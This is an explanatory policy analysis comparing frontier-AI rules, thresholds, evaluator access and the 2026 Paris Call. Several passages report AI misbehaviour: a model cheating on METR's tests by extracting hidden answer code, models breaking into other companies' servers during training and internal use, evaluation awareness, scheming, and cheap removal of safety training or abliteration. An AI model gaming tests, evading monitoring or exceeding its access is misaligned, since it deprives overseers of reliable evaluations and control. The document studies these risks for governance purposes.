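Mistral AI, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, has long preferred rules on how AI is used. During the 2023 negotiations over the EU's AI Act, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that lawmakers should regulate applications rather than the underlying models. Mistral later signed the EU's Code, which suggests it can work with some rules on models.

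Hugging Face depends on open release even more, because it hosts other people's models. More than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models, according to Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). Nvidia has agreed to buy the company for $12.9 billion, and the deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Nvidia's Huang helped write an open letter arguing that open weights spread AI leadership across companies, institutions and communities. Start-ups and universities can build on a capable model without paying to train one, and Nvidia can sell them the chips to run it.

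Safety research is a less commercial reason to protect open weights. A researcher who wants to know why a model deceives people needs to look at its internal calculations, change some of them and run it again. A hosted service normally returns only text, and its owner can alter or retire the model during a study. If only companies could examine the internals of frontier models, the public would have to rely on those companies for much of what it knows about the risks. A law could require companies to give researchers access, but someone would have to decide which researchers qualify, and might reject outsiders whose questions are unwelcome.

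Defenders of the gate reply that published weights are permanent and their safeguards are cheap to remove. In 2023 researchers stripped the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Retraining a larger model costs more, but still a tiny fraction of what it costs to build one. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small downloadable models for this reason. Defenders therefore consider the gate fair, because it treats the open model as more dangerous when it is.

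Developers can remove some dangerous knowledge from a model before they release it. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute filtered texts about biological threats out of a model's training data. The model then resisted a good deal of retraining meant to restore the knowledge, but it could still use such information when someone put it into the prompt. Filtering is also harder for hacking, because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

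A release gate could accommodate open-weight models by testing them in the form that users will get. Evaluators would receive a fixed budget to strip a model's safeguards and retrain it, and would then test what it could do. Most open models would pass because they lack the dangerous skill, so the gate would in effect ban open release only for the few that have it. Open-weight developers can answer that holding back one of those few achieves little if a Chinese company has already published an equally capable model. That is a reasonable argument about later releases, and it makes the decision to release the first such model much more important.

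### The regulatory capture argument

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. Opponents of AI licensing use the term more broadly, for rules that large companies support because those rules keep competitors out. The argument has five steps:

1. A safety law creates costs that depend little on a company's size, such as lawyers, evaluators and incident reports.
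2. A large developer spreads these costs over billions of dollars in sales, while a start-up pays them out of its investors' money.
3. Some start-ups never train a competing model, or sell themselves to a larger company.
4. The remaining developers face fewer competitors and can charge more.
5. Those developers supply most of the regulator's information and many of its experts, so they can shape the next set of rules as well.

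David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, used this argument against Amodei's plan on 30 November. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, adding that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use, as VandeHei and Allen reported. He particularly objected to a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of the amount used to train a leading frontier model, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks also thinks the danger is exaggerated. In September he said safety was up to developers and that "this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

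His point about the threshold is sound. At the prices used earlier for the EU's rules, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million. If a safety programme cost $5 million, it would add more than a third to the computing bill of a developer that only just crossed the threshold. It would add less than half a percent to the bill for a model trained with 10^27 operations, which would be about $1.4 billion.

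But some laws already avoid this problem. California and New York impose their fullest duties only on developers with high revenue, and their compute threshold is ten times the one Sacks criticised. The EU's model rules have no revenue test, so his complaint applies better to them.

The custom models that Sacks mentions mostly fall outside all of these laws. A business typically adapts an existing model, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the business counts as the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than about a third of the original computation. Training a small model from scratch also falls far below the threshold of 10^25 operations. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 7 billion parameters that learns from 2 trillion pieces of text needs about 8 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth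 of the threshold.

A high compute threshold protects small competitors but may miss a model that has a dangerous skill and took little compute to train. DeepSeek's V3 came close to the best American models at the end of 2024 with only about 3 × 10^24 training operations, which is below even the EU's threshold.

There are few good figures for the cost of frontier rules. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated costs for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. For a system worth €170,000, it estimated €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or roughly 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. That is a real burden for a small supplier, but it is a poor guide to the costs for a frontier developer, whose tests may need biology specialists and a great deal of computing power.

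The companies' behaviour only partly fits the theory. Meta could absorb compliance costs far more easily than most start-ups, yet it opposes more rules than Anthropic does. Amodei's November principles would let the government halt Anthropic's training runs and leave the company open to lawsuits, and neither measure would protect it from competition. Anthropic's leaked October draft looks more like capture, since it let developers pay evaluators who had certified themselves. Smaller companies also have reason to be wary when their largest rivals offer to write the standards. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, objected when Anthropic proposed that laboratories set joint safety standards, according to Ingham.

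### Money in Washington and in the 2026 elections

Companies on both sides pay to influence the rules. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. These totals cover every subject the companies lobby on, and Meta lobbies on many besides AI, including privacy and children's safety.

The campaign groups are easier to sort by their aims. The table shows the money raised or promised by February 2026, before most of the campaign took place.

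| Group | Main backers | What it wants | Early funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI | A light federal standard in place of state laws | $125 million raised in 2025 |
| Meta's political groups | Meta | State politicians friendly to the AI industry | $65 million committed |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | Stronger safety rules | $20 million from Anthropic |

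Industry groups that want light rules therefore started with about nine times as much money as Anthropic had given to the other side. Anthropic's donation still weakens any claim that it is a bystander. A company that asks for regulation and helps elect the officials who oversee regulators should expect people like Sacks to ask what it gains.

It is hard to tell what the money achieved. The groups support candidates from both parties, so the Democratic victory in November is not by itself a defeat for the industry. But the spending did not prevent the election of a Congress more interested in regulation. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill for 2027, according to Parekh, and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, promised at Huang's hearing to fight for "aggressive action" on AI. Parekh also notes that candidates for governor who promised tougher rules on data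 centres won in states from Texas to Ohio and Georgia. Voters there were more concerned with power supplies and land use than with the release of models, but the results show that a candidate can oppose the industry on a major issue and still win.

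## What the rules should prevent and when they should apply

Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei both want AI to be safe, but Huang is mostly talking about faulty products, and Amodei about a model that helps someone make a weapon or escapes its developer's control. A law written for one of these dangers will miss much of the other. Timing matters as much, because a test just before release comes too late to prevent anything the model did during months of internal use.

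### Five aims and the rules that suit them

| Aim | Rule that suits it | Models it should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons | Tests for dangerous skills before outsiders get access; limits on who may use the model | Any model with the skill, whatever its size |
| Prevent loss of control | Containment and monitoring during training and internal use | The most capable models, including those a company never releases |
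| Preserve national advantage | Export controls; protection against theft | The country's best models |
| Control content | Registration of public services; tests of their answers | Every public chatbot, even one with a modest model |
| Protect consumers | Product standards, warnings to users, the right to sue | Any product that uses AI |

Suppose one company makes a small companion chatbot for teenagers, another sells a specialised biology model to laboratories, and a third runs a research agent it will never release. Consumer law and China's registration rules deal mainly with the chatbot. A rule against misuse matters most for the biology model, which may be far too small to count as a frontier model. The research agent has no customers, so only a rule about loss of control would reliably cover it. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face breach came from a model like this research agent.

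Misuse requires a person with access, so a developer can reduce the risk by choosing its customers. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Choosing customers does not address the risk of a model misbehaving on the developer's own network.

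National advantage can conflict with safety testing. In June the United States temporarily stopped foreign users from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic later declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although similar American organisations had access. Whatever Anthropic's reason, limiting access to domestic organisations can exclude one of the few public bodies with long experience of testing frontier models.

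The aim of the rules also affects who should test the models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues for a federal role partly because the government has classified intelligence and expertise in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence. This is a strong argument for federal tests of misuse but a weaker one for tests of loss of control, because governments have no comparable experience with software that deceives its makers. AI companies and a few small evaluation groups have most of that knowledge.

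### Compute, capability and revenue thresholds

Any threshold is imprecise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Newsom convened, points out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold draws a sharp boundary. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 0.9 × 10^26, but California's law covers only the larger one.

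A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. The computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate it grows 16-fold in two years, so the threshold gradually covers models no longer near the frontier. Developers also learn to reach the same capability with less computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which supports compute thresholds, acknowledges this as a key difficulty. If the computation needed for a dangerous skill halved every year, a skill that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would fall below California's threshold after about a year and below the EU's after a little more than four years.

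Developers report their own computing figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check them. A developer might also stay below a computing threshold by splitting up a training run or by distillation, training a small model on the answers of a large one.

These thresholds don't count computation spent after training, although a model can often do more if it has longer to work. A model that uses 200 billion parameters at a time needs roughly 4 × 10^11 operations to produce one piece of a word. If it writes ten million pieces while searching for a flaw in a bank's software, it uses about 4 × 10^18 operations, or a 25-millionth of California's threshold. The extra computation may determine whether the attack succeeds, but it doesn't change the model's legal status. *Beyond Training* (2026) therefore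 treats compute thresholds as a useful first screen that does not govern what happens after training.

A capability threshold deals with these problems by basing coverage on what a model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. This definition updates itself as the field advances, but a model would drop out of the class after falling more than a year behind, even if it could still do as much damage, and the biology model might never enter it. The paper suggests that regulators could add separate thresholds for particular risks. A developer would still have to pay to train its model before learning whether it was covered, and the answer would depend on the quality of the tests.

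Revenue is much easier to check, and a revenue threshold spares start-ups, but revenue doesn't measure what a model can do. A laboratory backed by rich investors or a government could train a frontier model before selling anything. Anthropic (2026) tried to address this problem in its June framework, the detailed version of Amodei's plan. The framework would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

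The spending test would cover a rich laboratory with no sales. If Amodei's later plan keeps the financial conditions, they would exempt the small developers David Sacks had in mind when he attacked the 10^25 figure, but also a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. Anthropic concedes that a capability threshold may become necessary as training costs fall.

### Four points at which a rule can apply

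**Before training**, stopping costs the least because the developer has not yet paid for the run, and the danger does not yet exist. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that governments should base their action on the size of a planned run because tests cannot find dangers that nobody thought to test for. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who accept oversight may train potentially risky models. Access to the newest chips could depend on accepting it. The paper argues that the burden would be low because only a few companies carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year.

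The Medicare breach supports early rules because it happened during training. The main difficulty is that officials cannot examine a model that doesn't exist yet, so they would have to guess what it will be able to do and would sometimes stop a harmless and useful one. A milder rule, requiring inspection of the closed environment where the model will train, avoids most of this guesswork.

**Before internal use**, testers can examine a model that has not yet had access to the company's code and computers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that a misaligned model could try to corrupt its successor long before release. It also thinks many risks depend as much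 on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo is paid for this kind of work and so benefits from the conclusion, but the order of events in 2026 supports it.

A one-time approval before internal use is hard to design. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces the weakness of current laws to product regulation, which assumes that development ends before deployment begins and that the risks come from use outside the company. Internal models can change faster than released ones because no customer needs a stable version, so an approval could soon be out of date.

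METR now considers periodic reviews of a whole company a much more promising way to assess risks from misalignment than evaluating one model at its public launch (*June 2026 progress report*, 2026). In February and March 2026, it examined the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

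Two pilots announced in November place evaluators at OpenAI for longer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the research group's plan to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research acknowledges that the need to assess models during training depends on whether scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own goals, is much easier to detect then than in the final version. The pilots could provide some evidence on this.

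Before release, evaluators can test almost exactly what the public will get, and the developer can still hold it back. After that, open weights can't be held back. But a hosted model keeps changing after launch. UK AI Security Institute researchers recommend testing at intervals throughout a model's life, for instance when a company connects it to web search or lets customers fine-tune it. A model that was safe at launch may not be safe after such changes.

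If rules apply only **after an incident**, officials know what went wrong, and companies whose models cause no trouble face little burden. Zuckerberg and the White House rely mainly on this approach, which depends on the company recognising the incident and reporting it promptly. An incident rule is most valuable if it also covers near misses. American aviation has reporting systems for near misses as well as crashes, whereas California's law leaves out many incidents in which nobody got hurt.

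### How long outside evaluators have had

A test before release is only useful if the evaluators have time to carry it out. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, gathered the published figures, including these:

| Model | Released | Outside evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks (accounts differ) |
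| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

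Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of these evaluations. GPT-5 came closest to that, since METR received a first version four weeks before launch. An AI model did much of the research for the list, and miclchen only spot-checked it. The list also omits evaluations whose length nobody disclosed, so the usual time may be longer or shorter.

The evaluators' comments suggest that the short periods limited their work. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. METR noted that it had evaluated o3 in "only three weeks". Even Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

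Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that, with more time, evaluators could design tests for the particular model, fix faults in them and run them again. They would then be less likely to miss a dangerous skill or to report one that the model doesn't have.

Besides having too little time, evaluators can often only send the model questions and read its answers. If they could also examine its internal calculations or retrain it, they could look for abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal. To allow this, the developer would have to assign staff, protect its secrets and perhaps delay the launch. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the security and staffing demands with safeguards that other industries already use. Any delay may also be short, since a company that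 uses a model internally for months before launch could let evaluators test it then.

### Legislating now or waiting for better tests

Amodei waited until this year to support binding rules partly because of the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He thinks governments may later have to treat the most powerful systems less like aircraft and more like nuclear materials.

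The case for waiting is that the tests are still poor. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) went through OpenAI's June blueprint provision by provision and found that the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors the blueprint needs did not yet exist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also calls outside assessment of frontier models "relatively nascent".

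METR (2026) gives a striking example from its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

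| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

If a law had barred the release of models with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed by the standard method and failed by the other two. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but to do so it needed other scores that OpenAI had supplied, as well as the long-term trend.

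A model that behaves better in tests may still be unsafe. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's rather open misbehaviour. If a later model behaved much better, METR might worry that it had learned to avoid detection, and an ordinary pre-release test could not rule this out. Apollo Research describes the related problem of evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and behaves more safely than it would in real use.

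Measurement does not seem to be catching up with AI capabilities. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

Outsiders also find it hard to check the evaluators. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained very uncertain about it.

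The immaturity of testing is a good argument against a law that lets a single score decide whether a company may release a model, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to give testers access and time and to report incidents. Officials can enforce those duties before the science of testing matures, and the results would help it develop. Waiting also has a downside if models improve faster than the tests do.

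Anthropic proposes a gradual start. Developers would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage, and lawmakers could begin with light enforcement. Under one option, the agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own view of a model's risk. These violations could include a missing report, an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, or an evaluation that allowed too little time or access. Giving evaluators only three working days could then be enough grounds for blocking a company's next model.

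### A hypothetical model, date by date

This hypothetical example assumes that the law stays as it was in early December 2026. An American company with yearly revenue of $5 billion trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations from 1 February to 30 April 2027. It uses the model internally for three months and plans to offer it as a service in California, the EU, South Korea and China on 1 August. It has signed both the White House Accord and the EU's code. The last column combines Amodei's November principles with the details in Anthropic's June framework.

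| Date | What the law requires | What the Accord adds | What Amodei would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February: training starts | California: publish a safety framework and follow it. EU: notify the Commission. South Korea and China: probably nothing yet | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment, with a safety team, outside auditor and board committee to check the controls | A risk assessment at the start; the government could block training |
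| 1 May: internal use starts | California: send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. EU: disputed. South Korea and China: probably nothing yet | The same controls, if "deployment" includes internal use | A new risk assessment; the government could block internal use; a wait before the model helps build its successor |
| 1 August: planned release | California: publish summaries of the risk assessments. EU: meet the Act's model duties and send the AI Office a report. South Korea: manage risks and submit the results. China: obtain registration first | No separate test or approval | Tests by an agency or licensed evaluator; the government could block release |

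The EU's deadline comes first. If computation is spread evenly over the 89 days of training, the model crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations on 5 February, after 5 percent of the run. But the company's notice to the Commission is due earlier, because the company knows from its plans that the model will cross the threshold. The model doesn't pass California's threshold of 10^26 until mid-March, but California's law already applies on 1 February because it counts the computation a developer intends to use.

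The law is weakest from May to July. By default, California receives summaries of internal risk every three months, so the first one about this model might arrive when internal use is nearly over. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) leaves open whether the EU law applies to internal use and sets out arguments on both sides. Anthropic's June framework would not have helped much, because it asks for a risk report at least every six months, and the model's whole internal period could fall between two reports. Amodei's November principles would close this gap by requiring an assessment when internal use begins. With a 90-day waiting period, the model could not help build its successor until 30 July, compared with 15 May under the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself.

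Now suppose that on 10 June the model breaks into another company's server and copies some files, without deceiving its developer or hurting anyone. California's law would probably not require a report. The EU's code would require one within five days if the event counts as a serious cybersecurity breach and the Act applies to internal use. The Accord doesn't require reports, although the White House task force has told developers to report incidents. Anthropic's June framework defines a critical safety incident almost as California does, so it might not cover the break-in either. Amodei's later call to disclose "serious incidents" might cover it, depending on how Congress defined them.

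On 1 August the company can launch in California, the EU and South Korea without prior approval. Only China requires clearance before launch, and a foreign company would also have to comply with Chinese rules on foreign investment. Amodei's plan would also require a test before the American launch, covering dangers such as biological weapons. The Chinese assessment has no pass mark for these dangers.

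## How joint declarations word the disagreement

Governments and companies that disagree about aims, timing and penalties still signed joint texts on frontier AI in 2026. The most detailed is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, which came out of a meeting French President Emmanuel Macron held in Paris and by video with about fifty leaders, company heads and researchers. Its signatories include Norway, which wants mandatory testing under an international agreement; Japan, whose AI law has no fines for developers; and Mistral AI, whose chief executive once argued against regulating models at all.

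The signatories could all agree to the joint declarations because the firm promises mostly cover things they had already accepted, while the declarations use softer verbs for contested subjects. They leave the hardest question, what standard a model must meet, to national authorities.

### Who commits and who only recognises

Signatories who "commit" to something promise to do it, and others can later check whether they did. If they only "recognize" or "acknowledge" it, they accept that it is true or important but break no promise by doing nothing about it. No court enforces either kind of wording, but diplomats and lawyers still argue over the verbs because critics will quote them later.

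The table sorts the main statements in the full text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). "We" means all the signatories.

| Who | Verb | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Policy makers, researchers and developers | are committed to | A common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks |
| Policy makers, researchers and developers | are committed to | Information sharing, reporting and early warning |
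| We | agree | To publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and create a public repository |
| We | commit | To strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| We | recognize | The value of better incident reporting |
| Policy makers | commit | To confidential channels for whistleblowers |
| Policy makers | recognize | The need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage |
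| Developers | commit | To disclose capabilities and known risks, support independent evaluation (with qualifiers), and build ways to shut models down |
| Developers | recognize | The importance of continuous risk management, monitoring and internal testing |
| Developers | acknowledge | The risk that people remove a model's safeguards |

Whistleblower channels are the only thing governments commit to by themselves. On new law they only "recognize the need", so Britain could sign without committing to the bill it has put off since 2024. Lawyers for victims and for AI companies could both cite the sentence about responsibility for damage, because it would protect people who suffer harm, including harm that crosses borders, and give companies "legal certainty for their economic development".

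In their paragraph on internal governance, the developers commit only to "working on" a clear governance structure. The paragraph uses the word "must" before a demanding list of measures, including real-time monitoring of new capabilities and reporting lines that protect internal researchers, but the developers only "recognize the importance" of these measures. The six companies in the White House Accord went further by promising to set up a safety team, an auditor and a board committee.

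The text uses its weakest verb, "acknowledge", for open-weight models. The developers acknowledge the risk of abliteration, a technique that finds and removes the pattern in a model's internal calculations associated with refusing requests, and the importance of dealing with that risk while keeping the benefits of open-weight development. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open release, and Anthropic, which keeps its weights secret, could both agree to that wording because it doesn't settle what anyone should do.

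### What the qualifiers allow

The promise on outside testing has the most loopholes. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence ends with a second condition, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". No one is responsible for deciding what is appropriate, so in practice each developer will decide for itself.

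Some qualification makes sense. Synthesia, one of the signatories, makes software that generates videos of talking presenters, and there would be little point in spending weeks testing whether it can help build a bioweapon. The phrase "proportionate to the risk" already covers this case. The wording about existing practices instead protects the way companies work with evaluators now. A developer that gave evaluators three working days, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, could fairly call this consistent with existing practice.

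The shutdown promise is firmer. Developers commit, without the qualifier "where appropriate", to mechanisms that can stop a model's operations, "including during training and internal use". Most current laws are weak on these stages, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during them. The promise covers only operations "within their control", so Mistral does not have to recall copies of its models that other people have downloaded. It also requires developers to have a shutdown mechanism but not to use it. A company could watch an agent enter a hospital's computers and leave it running without breaking the promise, because the text specifies no event that should trigger a shutdown.

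The commitment on incident reports weakens after the opening sentence, which says all three groups are "committed to" reporting and early warning. A few lines later, the signatories recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no time limit for reporting, so another delay like OpenAI's after the Medicare breach would be embarrassing but hard to call a violation.

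The agreement to publish test findings is easier to check, because a public repository should contain some of them within a year or so. Its usefulness will depend on who decides which findings are "sensitive". If companies hold back as much as Anthropic did from METR's October assessment, outsiders will have little information with which to check the published conclusions.

### Strict compliance with standards that may not exist

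The firmest language in the Call is a commitment to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". These standards are those "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so how much the commitment adds depends on the country. The authorities are to oversee compliance throughout a model's life, with help from independent evaluators.

The EU already has the AI Act and its code of practice, and OpenAI would have to obey the Act even if it had not gone to Paris. Britain has no statute on frontier models, but the commitment could gain substance there if the AI Security Institute publishes the standards it is developing and the government adopts them. In the United States, the binding rules come from California and soon New York, which are not national authorities in the ordinary sense.

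The words "or recognized" widen the gap because an authority could recognise a standard that the industry wrote. If the White House task force accepted the minimum internal standards that companies are to set under the accord, strict compliance would mean that each company follows its own rules. The wording is also odd because the "we" who make this commitment include the president of Finland, who doesn't train models and so cannot comply with a standard for them.

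Norway can read the passage as support for binding rules under public oversight, while Japan can read it as support for the guidance it already gives. Both readings are reasonable, so both governments can accept the passage, but it does little to settle whether the rules should be binding.

The Paris Call sets no shared limit on risk, so no test result obliges a developer to hold a model back. It refers to the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" but sets no deadlines or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacks teeth, and on the wording alone this criticism is correct.

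Supporters of the Call can answer that the companies accepted oversight by public authorities from training onwards, which is not part of the White House Accord. A government that later writes strict standards can remind them of this. Some people who want much stronger rules apparently thought this was valuable. Yoshua Bengio had asked the Security Council for licensing, and his safety organisation, LawZero, endorsed the Call. So did SaferAI, which has pressed the European Commission to use its powers firmly.

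Macron overstated the result when he announced that everyone had made commitments on three priorities, including better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models. Not everyone at the meeting signed, and the promise of independent evaluation came with all the qualifiers above.

### Who signed the Paris Call

Signatory counts differ because the list kept changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups, and describes the statement as open to new endorsements. The Dutch government published its own list on 10 November with nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies. Stanciuc's report that evening still used the shorter list of countries.

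The missing company is Sakana AI of Tokyo. It may have withdrawn, or the Dutch list may simply omit it. The Dutch list also leaves out the civil society groups, perhaps because it is only for heads of state, heads of government and chief executives.

The text also changed slightly. In the Canadian version, the signatories want urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version add "verification", which means checking whether developers do what they claim. This matters a great deal to the governments behind the Call for Control, and its late addition suggests that somebody asked for it. However, it is listed among the points of consensus, not the commitments.

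Five of the first six governments to join the Paris Call had also signed the original Call for Control. The sixth, France, had not signed it at first, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The three governments that joined the Paris Call later had not signed the Call for Control, so the softer text attracted new support. But it also lost some, since 15 of the Call for Control's original 20 countries, including Germany and Australia, are not on the Dutch list. Those 15 had already asked for more than the Paris Call offers, so its demands are probably not why they are missing.

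US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. On the companies' side of the agreement, Google's absence matters most because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have the strongest public models. Several companies that signed, such as Synthesia and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, do not compete at that level.

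### The same devices since Bletchley

The Paris Call credits earlier efforts with laying the groundwork, including the Seoul commitments, a meeting on AI at the G7 gathering in Evian, and the Call for Control. Britain and Japan signed the Paris Call although they had declined to sign the Call for Control petition. Signing didn't commit them to the petition's requests, because the text credits its contribution without endorsing what it asks for. Similarly, mentioning Evian links the Paris Call to the G7, which includes the United States, without attributing any position to Washington.

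The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 used many of these devices first. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They said its developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but did not require the tests. They also accepted that national approaches might differ according to circumstances and law, an early version of the Paris Call's "competent national authorities". This wording allowed China to keep registering chatbots while the United States kept relying on promises.

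At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, about sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. It commended the earlier summits for their work on safety but only "noted" the voluntary commitments that companies had made there, a word that expresses very little support. The United States and Britain still refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit, while the British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about national security. Vague wording makes a text easier to sign, but it can also give a government that wants more a reason not to.

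More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026. The declaration was mostly about access, growth and spreading AI's benefits. On safety, it recognised the importance of voluntary measures led by industry, which were already American policy, and did not call for mandatory tests.

The number of signatories to these texts tends to fall as the demands on developers become more specific. More than 80 countries signed the New Delhi text, which asked for very little. The Call for Control asked for mandatory testing and began with 20 signatories. The Paris Call is an exception, with softer demands than the Call for Control and fewer governments. It is also the only one of these texts that companies signed alongside governments, so negotiators had to find wording that company lawyers would accept too.

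### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest text almost entirely avoids specifying who must do what. On 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, published ten principles for AI at a Buckingham Palace reception. The principles grew out of a meeting King Charles held at Dumfries House in Scotland in September and the confidential talks that followed.

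*Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper the New Statesman, lists all ten principles. Their grammatical subjects are AI, power, accountability and prudence, never a company or government, so the headline principles give nobody in particular a duty. For example, Dario Amodei can read "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" as support for slowing the whole industry, while Jensen Huang, who wants development to go as fast as possible, can read it to mean that a company should test its product in a sealed laboratory.

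Another principle holds that "human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". Accountability means that some person answers for what happens, possibly afterwards. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press report, restated this as a much stronger demand, that humans must always be in control. A company could meet the original principle, but not the stronger one, by letting an AI agent run a power grid without supervision and naming an executive to answer for the results.

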